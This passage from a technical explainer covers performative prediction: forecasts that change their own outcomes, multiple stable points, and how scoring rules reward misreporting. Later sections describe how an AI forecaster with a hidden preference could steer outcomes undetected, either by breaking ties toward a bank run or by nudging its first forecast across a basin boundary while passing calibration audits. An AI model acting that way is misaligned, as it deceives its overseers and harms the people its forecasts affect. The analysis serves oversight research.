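|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 36.7% | 75.9% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 85.8% |

Both newspapers follow the same honest procedure, and a difference of two points in the opening figure decides whether the bank will probably survive. (A forecaster that knew where the boundary lay could exploit it.)

A stable point with a slope above 1 always has other stable points on both sides, unless it is 0% or 100% itself. Just above 60%, the true probability of a run is higher than the printed one. At 100% it can't be higher, so the two must meet again somewhere above 60%. By the same argument, they must also meet somewhere below 60%.

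Weakening the forecast's influence removes the extra stable points. Suppose the newspaper reaches depositors on only three days in four, and on the other days the probability of a run is 50% whatever the newspaper printed. The steepest slope then falls from about 1.25 to 0.93, and only one forecast, about 34%, matches the probability of a run that it produces.

Dong and Ratliff's *Which Echo Chamber?* studies basins of attraction for trained models. In its main example, an employer repeatedly trains a hiring model on past applicants from two groups that are equally productive by construction. When one group makes up less than 30% of those hired, fewer of its members apply next time; above 30%, more apply, until they are half the pool. Dong and Ratliff simulated 300 rounds from two starting models, one favourable to this group and one unfavourable. Both runs ended with a model that ignored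 group membership, but after the unfavourable start, the group had largely stopped applying. Anyone who inspected only the final hiring rule would have found it fair in both cases. Because this is a toy simulation, it shows that starting conditions can have such lasting effects, but not that they do at real employers.

### Reactions that push the other way

Strong influence doesn't always create several stable points. If the true probability stays level or falls as the printed forecast rises, the two can be equal at most once, so there is at most one stable point, however strongly people react.

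Traffic forecasts often change the traffic they predict, because drivers avoid roads that are expected to be congested. Suppose drivers respond so strongly that when a navigation service predicts congestion with probability p, the true probability becomes 1 − p. Only a forecast of 50% is then accurate. A service that starts at 30% and updates its forecast to match what it observes will see congestion 70% of the time, switch to 70%, see 30%, and alternate forever. If it moved only halfway toward each observed figure, it would reach 50% in one step.

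Step size also matters when there are several forecasters. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, model forecasters who predict the same outcome and push it away from their own predictions. Under mild conditions there is one stable point, which is also the performative optimum, and forecasters who adjust their models in small enough steps reach it. But for any fixed step size, their behaviour can become chaotic if their combined influence is large enough. Two sequences of models with different starting points can then keep coming arbitrarily close together and moving apart forever. The same can happen with a single forecaster with enough influence.

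### Decisions made by cut-off

All of this assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where outcomes jump instead. A model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½, and 1 if θ is less than ½. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Each of these predictions is as wrong as it could be, and no stable point exists.

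Jumps like this are common because people often act on forecasts by applying a cut-off. Suppose a school gives a tutor to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. Certain students have a 40% chance of graduating without a tutor and a 70% chance with one. If the school's model predicts 40%, they get tutors and 70% of them graduate. If it predicts 70%, they get no tutors and 40% graduate. Their chance of graduating drops from 70% to 40% when the forecast rises past the cut-off, so no forecast comes true.

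Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite Wisconsin's public schools as a real case in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They report that the graduation rate jumps at the cut-off, and that students below it were much more likely to graduate than those above it.

A cut-off can also create two stable points, as with the cancer patients who got radiotherapy only if their predicted survival was above 30%. The cancer centre withholds treatment from patients with poor forecasts, which makes those forecasts true, whereas the school helps students with poor forecasts and so makes the forecasts false.

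### How hard is it to find a stable point?

When f is continuous, anyone who knows f can easily find a stable forecast of a single probability. With many parameters, finding a stable forecast can be impossible in practice, even when one certainly exists.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even one stable model is PPAD-hard in general once εβ/γ is above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. A typical problem in the class gives the start of one path in a huge network of one-way paths and asks for the end of a path. Following the path may take exponentially many steps. A fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is a set of strategies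 from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists think it unlikely that such a method exists.

The result holds even for squared error, with data that shift linearly with the parameters and each parameter between 0 and 1. The proof needs a ratio only barely above 1 if the answer must be precise, but a larger one if a rough answer is enough. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that relies on refitting the model needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical problems may be much easier.

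An operator might try to push the ratio below 1 by adding a penalty for large parameters, which increases γ. But the penalty also changes which models are stable, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can eliminate the meaningful ones. For probability forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a scoring rule with such a penalty is no longer proper, so it stops rewarding honest reports even about outcomes the forecast can't affect, such as the weather.

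### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid both non-existence and hardness by letting the operator randomise. The operator keeps a list of models and deploys one at random. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the whole mixture produces.

To find such a mixture, they use no-regret learning, a standard idea from online learning. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero on any sequence of data, even if an opponent chooses each data point after seeing the current model. Several ordinary training methods have this property under suitable conditions, including gradient descent and refitting to all the data collected so far.

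Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of all the models a no-regret learner has deployed is stable, up to an error no larger than the learner's average regret. They assume that the loss is bounded, but nothing about how people react. A no-regret learner's guarantee holds even against an opponent who tailors the data to its models, and people who react to forecasts are at worst such an opponent. So no single model would have done much better than the learner on the data that appeared. Those data differ from what the models produce on average only by chance, and the differences have an expected value of zero.

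The result also covers people who remember earlier forecasts, whom the original framework excludes. In that case, the whole sequence of models is stable, meaning that no fixed model would have done better on average.

In the example with outcomes of 0 and 1, the learner can reach a stable mixture by predicting the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one. Its predictions are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and so on, approaching 0.5. About half the outcomes are 1, so no constant prediction would do better in the long run. But the outcome is 0 after every prediction of exactly 0.5 and 1 after every prediction just below 0.5. The mixture is stable even though its individual predictions are badly wrong, so a stable mixture isn't necessarily honest in the sense of f(p) = p.

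If the newspaper in the bank example prints the share of past cases that ended in a run, it is a no-regret learner. When the first case ends in a run, the newspaper next prints 100%, and the probability of another run is 94.6%. When the first case ends without a run, it next prints 0%, and the probability of a run is 8.1%. Over many cases, the printed figure settles at either 90% or 10%, depending largely on chance in the first few cases.

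This newspaper only counts past runs, yet it ends at the same stable points as an honest expert or a careful partisan. Ordinary learning tends to produce stability whatever the learner's operators want, so stability is weak evidence about a forecaster's aims. The forecaster may be stable only because someone kept refitting it to new data.

The hardness result applies to partisans too. Always finding the stable model a partisan prefers is at least as hard as finding any stable model, because the preferred model is itself stable. With a large model and strong influence, a partisan might therefore be unable to work out its options. But a partisan that publishes one probability at a time doesn't have this problem if it knows the reaction function.

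### A stable point can be the worst one

A stable point may have high performative risk even if it is unique and retraining reliably finds it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. If L is small, a stable model is nearly optimal. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that L can be so large that the bound is useless, and that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

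In their example, deploying a model θ produces the data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10. Retraining treats z as fixed, and the loss is then lowest at θ = z, so each round replaces θ with 0.75θ. The model shrinks toward 0, which is the only stable point. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at the two ends of the range:

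| Round of retraining | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | −25 |
| 1 | 7.5 | −14.1 |
| 2 | 5.6 | −7.9 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

The operator starts with the best possible model and makes it worse with every round, although each round looks like an improvement when measured on the latest data. The general bound doesn't rule out any model here, because it places the optimum within 15 units of the stable point and every model is within 10. With a wider range for θ, the gap in risk could be arbitrarily large.

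The loss in this example is half the squared error, (θ − z)²/2, minus z²/2. It therefore rewards large outcomes as well as accuracy, but retraining does not optimize for large outcomes because it holds the outcomes fixed. A stable point can also be bad when the loss measures only accuracy. In Perdomo's example of banks that each get a forecast of 50%, the stable forecast had the highest possible squared error.

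Miller and colleagues also find that the performative risk is convex if εβ/γ is at most ½ and the distribution map satisfies a further condition. An operator who can measure this risk can then find the optimum by repeatedly adjusting the model to reduce it.

A forecaster that stays at a poor stable point either isn't minimising its performative risk or doesn't know how. Staying there is therefore some evidence against its being a capable score-maximiser, but not against its being a careful partisan.

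### Which real forecasts might have several stable points?

More than one forecast can come true only if people's reactions pull the outcome strongly toward the forecast. Over some range, an extra point on the forecast must add at least one point to the true probability, or a cut-off must make the outcome jump. Bank runs, credit, markets and elections are the usual candidates, but researchers on performative prediction mostly illustrate them with invented or simulated examples.

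Bank runs have the kind of feedback that can produce more than one stable point, because a depositor has more reason to withdraw when others are likely to withdraw, as in Merton's parable of the Last National Bank. But the reaction curve in the newspaper example is invented, so it is not evidence that a forecast could move a real bank's prospects from 10% to 90%.

Credit is also a plausible case, because a high interest rate makes default more likely. Suppose a lender charges a high interest rate to anyone with a predicted risk of default above 15%. If certain borrowers default 10% of the time at the low rate and 20% of the time at the high one, a forecast of either 10% or 20% comes true. Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, which starts from real data, can't show this effect because it assumes that applicants' chance of default stays the same when they change features such as their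 number of open credit lines.

In markets, even the direction of the reaction is uncertain. Buyers who believe a forecast of high prices may push prices up, while traders who bet against it may push them down. Piliouras and Yu use competing hedge funds to motivate their model. In that model, predictions push the outcome away from the predicted value, and there is only one stable point. Their example is hypothetical, and a model in which predictions pull the outcome toward them could have several stable points.

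Elections are the least likely case to have more than one stable point. If voters rally to the underdog, only one forecast can come true. If they rally to the predicted winner, a second stable point would require a change in the forecast vote share to move the actual share by at least as much, which seems far too large an effect.

A forecast of who will win can have a larger effect on what it predicts, because a small shift in votes may decide a close race. Suppose that raising a candidate's published chance of winning from 0% to 100% would raise her expected vote share from 49.5% to 50.5%. If her share follows a bell curve centered on the expected share with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, forecasts of about 8%, 50% and 92% would each match her actual chance of winning. If the standard deviation is above 0.4 points, only a forecast of 50% would. Several stable points would therefore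 require an extremely close race with very little uncertainty about the vote share apart from the forecast's effect.

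## Does rewarding accuracy reward honest forecasts?

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster that can't affect the outcome maximizes its expected score by reporting its true beliefs. When the forecast does affect the outcome, a forecaster that maximizes only its score usually does best by misreporting. It starts with no preference about what happens to banks or depositors, but the rule gives it a reason to prefer some outcomes over others.

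### How a scoring rule creates a stake

Oesterheld and colleagues work from a 2007 theorem by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery, which builds every proper scoring rule from a convex function G. For a strictly proper rule on a yes-or-no question, G is a curve that bends upwards everywhere as p runs from 0 to 1. Write g(p) for its slope at p. A forecaster that reports p when the true probability is q has the expected score

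S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

The right-hand side describes the tangent line to the curve at p, and the score is the height of that line at q. A curve that bends upwards lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch. If q is fixed, the highest tangent line at q is therefore the one that touches the curve there, so the best report is q, which earns G(q). For the quadratic rule, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)² and g(p) = 4p − 2.

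The slope g(p) is also the difference between the forecaster's score if the event happens and its score if the event doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, a newspaper that prints 70% scores 0.82 if there is a run on the bank and 0.02 if there isn't. The difference, g(0.7), is 0.80, so the newspaper is better off if there is a run. If it had printed 30%, it would be better off by the same amount if there were no run, and if it had printed 50%, its score would be the same either way.

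This stake does no harm while the forecaster has no influence. But if the true probability is f(p), the expected score becomes G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). When the forecaster raises p slightly, this changes at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The part with f(p) − p rewards moving the report toward the truth. The part f′(p)g(p) is the forecaster's influence multiplied by its stake, and it rewards moving the truth. At a stable point f(p) − p is zero, but influence times stake generally isn't, so the forecaster can raise its score by moving away from the stable point. Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

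p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p).

For the quadratic rule, the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − ½), so the error in the best report equals the forecaster's influence times the report's distance from 50%.

### A worked misreport

Consider a second bank, in worse shape than the first, whose depositors pay only moderate attention to the newspaper:

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7).

Its only stable point is 70%, which earns 0.580 under the quadratic rule. But the best report is 76.7%. It makes the true probability of a run 71.3% and earns 0.585:

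| Printed probability | Resulting probability | Score for printing the resulting probability | Penalty for the error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 73% | 70.6% | 0.585 | 0.001 | 0.584 |
| **76.7%** | **71.3%** | **0.591** | **0.006** | **0.585** |
| 80% | 72% | 0.597 | 0.013 | 0.584 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.615 | 0.051 | 0.564 |

The exaggeration makes a run slightly more certain, and the benefit of that added certainty exceeds the small penalty for being wrong. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is almost zero for a small exaggeration but rises steeply as the exaggeration grows.

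Here the gain is less than 1% of the score, so a human expert might not bother with it. Up to a point, the distortion grows as the stable point moves further from 50% or the influence gets stronger. If the stable point were 87.5%, with the same slope of 0.2, the newspaper would do best to print 100%, and the probability of a run would be 90%. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is always 0% or 100% when a straight-line reaction function has a slope above ½. With a stable point of 70% and a slope of 0.6, for example, the newspaper would do best to print 100%, and the probability of a run would be 88%.

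The logarithmic rule is milder. For the second bank, the best report is 75.2%, which leads to a run with probability 71.0%. The rule also deters forecasts of 100% for any event that isn't certain, because a single miss would incur an infinite penalty.

For the first bank, which has stable points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a newspaper scored by the quadratic rule maximises its expected score by printing 100%. The probability of a run is then 94.6%, and the expected score is 0.892, compared with 0.82 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. A partisan that cared only about making the bank fail would also print 100%. The score-maximiser does so because failure is easier to predict than survival: a forecast of 100% leaves a 5.4% chance that the bank survives, while a forecast of 0% leaves an 8.1% chance of a run.

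### How common is the incentive to misreport?

No strictly proper rule avoids the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule and any point strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a reaction function for which that point is the only stable one, yet some other report scores higher. In the proof, first suppose that depositors make every forecast come true. The best report is then the one with the highest G, and because G bends upwards, some report has a higher G than the chosen point. Now suppose the depositors respond slightly less strongly, so that each resulting probability moves a little toward the chosen point. Only the forecast at that point now comes true exactly, but the other scores change so little that the report with the higher G still scores higher.

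For example, suppose that reporting a probability p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.6 + 0.99(p − 0.6). The only stable point is 60%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. Reporting 100% makes the true probability 99.6% and scores 0.992. The highest-scoring report is therefore 40 percentage points from the only honest one, but only 0.4 points from the true probability it produces.

To find out how common such cases are, Oesterheld and colleagues consider a reaction function drawn at random from a distribution over smooth functions. They prove that, with probability 1, no stable point strictly between 0% and 100% is an optimal report. For such a point to be optimal, influence times stake would have to be exactly zero there. That would take a coincidence, because either the reaction function would have to be perfectly flat at that point or the forecaster would have to have no stake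 there.

The theorem assumes that reactions vary smoothly and that their values and slopes are spread out enough to give such coincidences probability zero. Decisions by cut-off violate this assumption because the reaction function is flat everywhere except at the cut-off. In the radiotherapy example with a cut-off of 30%, the highest-scoring report for patients with fast-growing tumours is 20%, which comes true. The score-maximiser therefore reports honestly, but it chooses the honest forecast under which more patients die.

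For smooth reactions, the equation for the best report also limits the report's error. If L is the steepest slope of f, the error is at most L times the largest value of |g(p)/g′(p)|. That limit is L/2 for the quadratic rule and about 0.22L for the logarithmic rule. With a slope of 0.2, as for the second bank, the error is at most 10 percentage points under the quadratic rule and about 4.5 under the logarithmic rule. When L is below 1, dividing these limits by 1 − L gives the report's maximum distance from the stable point.

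Oesterheld and colleagues compared these limits with the optimal reports they computed for straight-line reaction functions. Under both rules, the largest error reached the limit for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes it was smaller than the limit, because nearly every forecast then almost comes true and no report can go below 0% or above 100%.

### Can a better scoring rule fix it?

For yes-or-no questions, the designer of a scoring rule can make the error as small as they like by choosing a curve whose slope is small compared with how fast that slope changes, such as an exponential curve. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most L/K. With K = 20, a newspaper that maximises its score prints 71.25% for the second bank, and runs happen 70.25% of the time.

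But this rule penalizes some mistakes far more than others. With K = 20, it penalizes a misreport of a given size about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents for accuracy near one-half. An AI model trained on such a rule might predict well where the penalties are large and badly where they are small.

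Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any scoring rule that keeps the error below a small guaranteed limit must have very uneven stakes, even among probabilities well away from 0% and 100%. For a given strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome, the unevenness grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks.

The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a strong preference between outcomes. Its G rises with p, so a stable point where the event is more likely always scores higher. If the event is a bank run, the forecaster prefers that a run happen. A designer could have the forecaster predict the bank's survival instead, but that requires knowing in advance which outcome is better.

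With three or more outcomes, even uneven stakes don't help. For any strength of influence, there is some error so small that no proper scoring rule can guarantee it. For weak influence, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than in proportion to the influence. The exponential curve works for two outcomes because a report can move along only one line, between 0% and 100%. With three outcomes a report can move in two independent directions, and no convex surface bends sharply enough in both, compared with its slope, over the whole range of reports. (The theorem covers rules that score one forecaster alone, and rules that score several forecasters jointly can create different incentives.)

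### A simulation with five outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five possible outcomes to estimate how large the errors typically are. For each outcome, they drew a random probability distribution over all five. The true distribution was the average of these five distributions, weighted by the reported probabilities. They then computed the report with the highest quadratic score and compared it with the distribution it produced.

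They generated 1,000 such reaction functions and stopped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes, leaving 948. The mean error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and resulting distributions, was 0.100. A forecaster would make an error of that size by reporting one outcome about 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. The reports were further from the stable point, by 0.152 on average.

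Errors tended to be larger when influence was stronger (correlation 0.31) and when the stable point was farther from an even split between the five outcomes (correlation 0.41). With two outcomes, the stable point's location also matters, but the direction of its effect depends on the slope. Under the quadratic rule with weak influence, the error grows as the stable point moves away from 50%, until the best report reaches 0% or 100%. With a slope above ½, the error is largest when the stable point is at 50%.

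The simulation is a toy model in which forecasters have a lot of influence. The line the researchers fitted to their results suggests an average maximum influence of about 0.56, so a one-point change in the report could move the truth by up to 0.56 points. Few public forecasts have that much effect. The reactions were also linear, and the forecaster knew them perfectly and computed the best report. The mean error of 0.100 is therefore not an estimate of how far real forecasters misreport, but it does suggest that misreporting can be more than negligible under these conditions.

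### Which stable point earns the most?

Suppose a forecaster has to be accurate, so it chooses only among stable points. The expected score at a stable point p is G(p). Because G bends upwards, a stable point that lies between others never has the highest score. In the first bank example, 60% is a weighted average of 10% and 90%. G(60%) must therefore be below the same weighted average of G(10%) and G(90%), and so below at least one of them.

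Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, the stable point with the highest score is an extreme point of the set of stable points, meaning it isn't a weighted average of the others. On a yes-or-no question, it is either the lowest or the highest stable probability.

If the scoring rule treats the two answers alike, the stable point with the highest expected score is the one furthest from 50%, where the outcome is most predictable. An asymmetric rule may give a less predictable stable point the highest expected score. The exponential rule, for example, gives a higher expected score at a stable point of 60% than at one of 5%, although the outcome is far less predictable at 60%.

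### Does a more predictable world mean a worse one?

Some researchers consider a preference for predictable outcomes dangerous in a very capable AI forecaster. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, want a forecaster not to optimise its choice of stable point at all, because of the usual concern about AI systems optimising for goals that differ from what people want. A forecaster that selects outcomes for their predictability pursues such a goal and has no reason to protect anything else.

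A forecaster's score on a question measures only how predictable the answer is, and for many questions the most predictable answer is a good one. A bank with full deposit insurance is easy to forecast because nobody has a reason to run, and smallpox cases became easy to forecast once the disease was gone. Some AI safety researchers fear that because people are hard to predict, the most predictable worlds may be those in which people are dead or under tight control. For that fear to apply, the forecaster must care about its total score over a great many questions, so that it gains from making human life in general simpler.

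The forecaster also needs enough influence, because the score can favour a catastrophic outcome only if some published forecast would bring it about. For the second bank, the available reports lead only to chances of a run between 56% and 76%.

A weaker concern, which needs neither of these assumptions, is that a scoring rule treating both answers alike doesn't account for whether the more predictable one is better for anyone. In the radiotherapy example, the higher score goes with more deaths, but with another treatment and cut-off it could go with more survivors. An operator who doesn't know the reaction function can't tell whether the score rewards forecasts that lead to better or worse outcomes.

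### Calibration as evidence against a score-maximiser

Calibration is better evidence against a pure score-maximiser than against a careful partisan, because a pure score-maximiser usually misreports. Suppose overseers flag a newspaper when the share of banks that suffer runs is more than two standard errors from the printed probability. An honest newspaper passes about 95% of the time. If all the banks are like the second one, a score-maximiser prints 76.7% when the true probability is 71.3%, and over 1,000 forecasts it passes only about 3% of the time. If the overseers initially thought there was a 5% chance that their newspaper was a pure score-maximiser, a pass would lower that to about 0.2%. With only 100 forecasts, a score-maximiser would pass about 75% of the time, so a pass would lower the 5% only to about 4%.

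This evidence is weaker when the best report is nearly accurate, as in the bank example, where publishing a 100% forecast of a run led to a run with probability 99.6%. It disappears when people react only once the forecast crosses a cut-off and the best report is exactly stable.

A forecaster that confines itself to stable points and chooses among them by outcome passes a calibration audit as often as an honest one, whether it chooses the outcome for the score or for some other reason. If the audit penalises miscalibration heavily enough, a score-maximiser has a reason to become this kind of forecaster. It would give up the extra score from exaggerating and choose the highest-scoring stable point instead.

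### Methods that reach stable points without ranking them

When a score-maximiser compares reports, it takes into account the outcome each report would cause. Several other methods compare reports while holding the outcome fixed, and these lead to stable points without favouring one over another.

Repeated retraining is the simplest, since each new report just matches the outcomes that followed the previous one. With gradual training, the learner makes a forecast, observes what happens, and adjusts the forecast in the direction that would have scored better given what happened. On average the adjustment is proportional to

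g′(p)(f(p) − p).

This is the earlier rate of change without the term f′(p)g(p), the forecaster's influence multiplied by its stake. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because the calculation treats the outcome as a constant even though the report affects it. At the second bank's stable point of 70%, the adjustment is zero, but a learner that followed the full rate of change would continue up to 76.7%.

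Treutlein and Hudson also describe this as a game between two parts of a forecaster. One part chooses the report p to get the best score given the current belief q, and the other chooses q to match f(p). If neither can improve its choice while the other's stays fixed, then p equals q and q equals f(p), so p is stable. If the reporting part instead moves first and anticipates how the belief will respond, it chooses the outcome as well as the report and becomes a score-maximiser.

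No-regret learning reaches stable points for a similar reason, if regret is defined suitably. A learner that only has to match the best constant forecast can have no regret even when many of its forecasts are badly wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter standard, comparing the learner with an expert who sees each forecast p and knows how people will react to it, but doesn't know the outcome. This expert always reports f(p). Under some continuity and boundedness conditions, the learner's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average error does.

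The expert's score depends on the outcomes that the learner's forecasts produced. If it depended on the outcomes the expert's own forecasts would have caused, the learner would have to find the performative optimum to avoid regret. Instead, the learner only has to be accurate. It doesn't have to settle at one stable point, and could alternate between 10% and 90% forever without accumulating regret.

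A prediction market can dilute the incentive to steer. In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, each trader submits a forecast, a proper scoring rule determines its reward, and the market forecast is an average weighted by the traders' capital. A trader with 1% of the capital has about 1% of the influence, so it gains little by exaggerating. If the second bank's depositors follow such a market, and equal traders use the quadratic rule, the figures are:

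| Number of traders | Market forecast | Resulting probability of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 70.05% | 70.01% |

Even one large trader can pull the market's average forecast away from the truth. The small traders would still forecast the outcome well, so their individual forecasts would be more accurate than the market's. The model also assumes that all traders know how people react to the market forecast and that each submits a single forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open what happens when traders forecast repeatedly and note that private information makes markets harder to analyse.

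None of these methods compares the score for a correct 10% forecast with the score for a correct 90% forecast. After the first bank's depositors respond to a forecast of 10% or 90%, the chance of a run matches that forecast, and a learner only selects the report that fits that chance. Similarly, when the other traders forecast 10%, a small trader can't move the market to 90% by itself, so it forecasts about 10% too.

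The stable point these methods reach still depends on accidents such as the starting forecast, and it may be a bad one. Treutlein and Hudson add that a forecaster with a stop-gradient might still influence outcomes to find a stable point. They consider it safer than a score-maximiser but would prefer a forecaster that predicts only what it can't influence.

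## How could a hidden objective choose among stable points?

When a learner only fits its forecasts to outcomes, the stable point it reaches depends on accidents such as its starting figure. A partisan forecaster could choose the stable point on purpose. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors also read the answer, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the system gave it. Nothing in her question favours any of these figures. Heitzig argues that any rule for picking one gives the system discretion, which a capable system could use to steer towards outcomes it prefers.

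To use this discretion for its own ends, a forecaster needs:

- a model of how people react, good enough to tell roughly which forecasts will come true;
- a preference about outcomes that persists from one question to the next, because the effects of a preference that changed at random would largely cancel out;
- freedom that the score does not remove, meaning a choice of reports that cost it little or nothing in accuracy.

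Counting stable points can understate this freedom. In the newspaper's bank-run example, f(p) is never far from p. If overseers tolerate errors of up to five percentage points, more than four fifths of all possible figures pass. But those figures have very different expected scores, so a forecaster whose objective also includes a high score can't choose freely among them.

### Breaking a tie

Suppose the newspaper's AI system has to stay accurate and wants a high score, but slightly prefers that the bank fail. It could choose its forecast in three steps:

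1. It estimates f(p) for each figure it might print and keeps the ones that would come true, which are 10%, 60% and 90%.
2. It computes their expected quadratic scores, which are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82, and drops 60%.
3. The two remaining figures have the same score, so it prints the one that makes a run more likely, which is 90%.

Suppose the system ranks stable forecasts by their score plus w times the probability of a run. The 90% forecast then beats the 10% forecast by 0.8w, so any positive w, however small, is enough to favor it. A preference too weak to noticeably reduce the system's accuracy can therefore determine whether the bank survives.

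When the scores differ, the preference has to outweigh the difference. In the radiotherapy example with a cut-off of 30%, forecasts of 40% and 20% survival both came true for patients with fast-growing tumours, with scores of 0.52 and 0.68. A forecaster that cared about survival would have to give up 0.16 of score to gain 20 percentage points of survival, so it would choose the 40% forecast only if its weight on survival were above 0.8. (This forecaster would have a hidden objective too, and its patients would be better off for it.)

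Exact ties are probably rare outside invented examples, but overseers who only see realised scores can't tell a near tie from an exact one. With a forecast of 90%, the newspaper scores 0.98 if there is a run and −0.62 if there isn't. These scores vary so much that overseers would need to see about 2,300 such forecasts before a shortfall of 0.02 in the average reached two standard errors.

### Would an ordinary predictor pick the easier prophecy?

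*Predictors as Agents*, a forum post, argued that a system trained purely for prediction would come to choose among self-confirming forecasts without anyone giving it a preference. In its example, a predictive model watches an AI laboratory through a camera, and the staff consult its forecasts. Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her, and she does. If it predicts that she will support him on a key issue, he tries to make peace, and she does. The post concluded that the model would output whichever forecast was easier to get right.

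The author later withdrew this argument. Suppose there are two self-confirming forecasts, A and B, and the model predicts A 70% of the time and B 30%. A then happens about 70% of the time, so the model's training data contain A and B in the proportions it already predicts. If B is easier to predict in detail, the model becomes good at B sooner, but that doesn't lead it to predict B more often. The author now expects such a model to settle on a mixture weighted towards simpler forecasts, because learning favours simple patterns.

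The retraction seems right for a model that learns by matching what happened, and it fits the earlier result that such learning doesn't compare the scores of different stable points. It doesn't cover a model rewarded directly for its score, which would gain by announcing the easier forecast more often, or a forecaster that already has a preference. If the model in the laboratory favoured feuds, it could start one between Alice and Bob without making a false prediction.

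A forecaster can make self-confirming forecasts without understanding its own influence. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, another forum post, considers an imaginary forecasting machine whose only knowledge of itself is that its predictions always seem to come true. Once the machine expects to make a forecast, it has a reason to think that forecast likely. It could therefore settle on a forecast that readers then fulfil, even though it aims only to predict and has no idea how readers react.

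### A small push across a basin boundary

A forecaster whose objective favors a run only has to publish a figure from which honest corrections will lead to the stable point with the run. The published figure doesn't have to be stable itself.

Suppose the newspaper covers many banks like the one in the example, so its editors can measure how often runs follow each edition. They print a first forecast and then correct it in every later edition to match the latest frequency. An honest system's first estimate is 50%. A system that wants runs gives 65% instead, which is above the boundary of 60% between the two basins of attraction:

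| Corrections made | First forecast 50% | First forecast 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.0% | 88.7% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 89.9% |

The forecast that leads to more runs is also the more accurate one. When the newspaper prints 50%, runs follow 47.6% of the time, an error of 2.4 percentage points. When it prints 65%, runs follow 66.0% of the time, an error of 1.0 points. Overseers would need about 8,400 forecasts of 65% to detect that error at two standard errors, but only about 1,700 forecasts of 50% to detect the honest system's error.

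The partisan system keeps this advantage as the forecasts drift. Its error never exceeds 2.2 points as its forecasts rise to 90%, while the honest system's error reaches 5.4 points as its forecasts fall to 10%. Over the first twenty editions, the expected penalty under the quadratic rule totals about 0.008 for the partisan system and 0.032 for the honest one, so an auditor who compared the two records would prefer the partisan system's.

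Only the first figure reflects the partisan's preference. Every later figure comes from an honest correction procedure that the editors could run themselves, so anyone inspecting how the newspaper now makes its forecasts would find nothing wrong. The partisan also needs to know less than it would to break a tie, because it only has to know that the boundary lies somewhere below 65%, not where the stable points are.

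The size of the push needed depends on how far the honest estimate is from the boundary. If the boundary is at 60%, an honest estimate of 50% has to be raised by more than ten points, but two points are enough for an estimate of 59%. In Heitzig's startup example, the boundary is at 80%, and the startup has a 40% chance of success if the system gives no answer. A system whose hidden objective was the startup's success would therefore have to overstate the startup's chances by more than 40 points, and anyone with an independent estimate would probably notice.

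A newspaper that has already settled at 10% is harder to move if its readers would dismiss a sudden jump to 65%. But a partisan could raise the forecast gradually, printing 15% and adding five points per edition until it reached 55% in the ninth, then printing 65%. If each edition covers one bank, the nine intermediate forecasts together overstate the expected number of runs by about a third of a run. Chance alone makes the number of runs vary by about 1.3, so outcomes would hardly ever reveal the manipulation. Editors could stop it by insisting on correcting each figure themselves, because an honest correction to any of these forecasts below 60% would lower it.

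### Changing the words around the number

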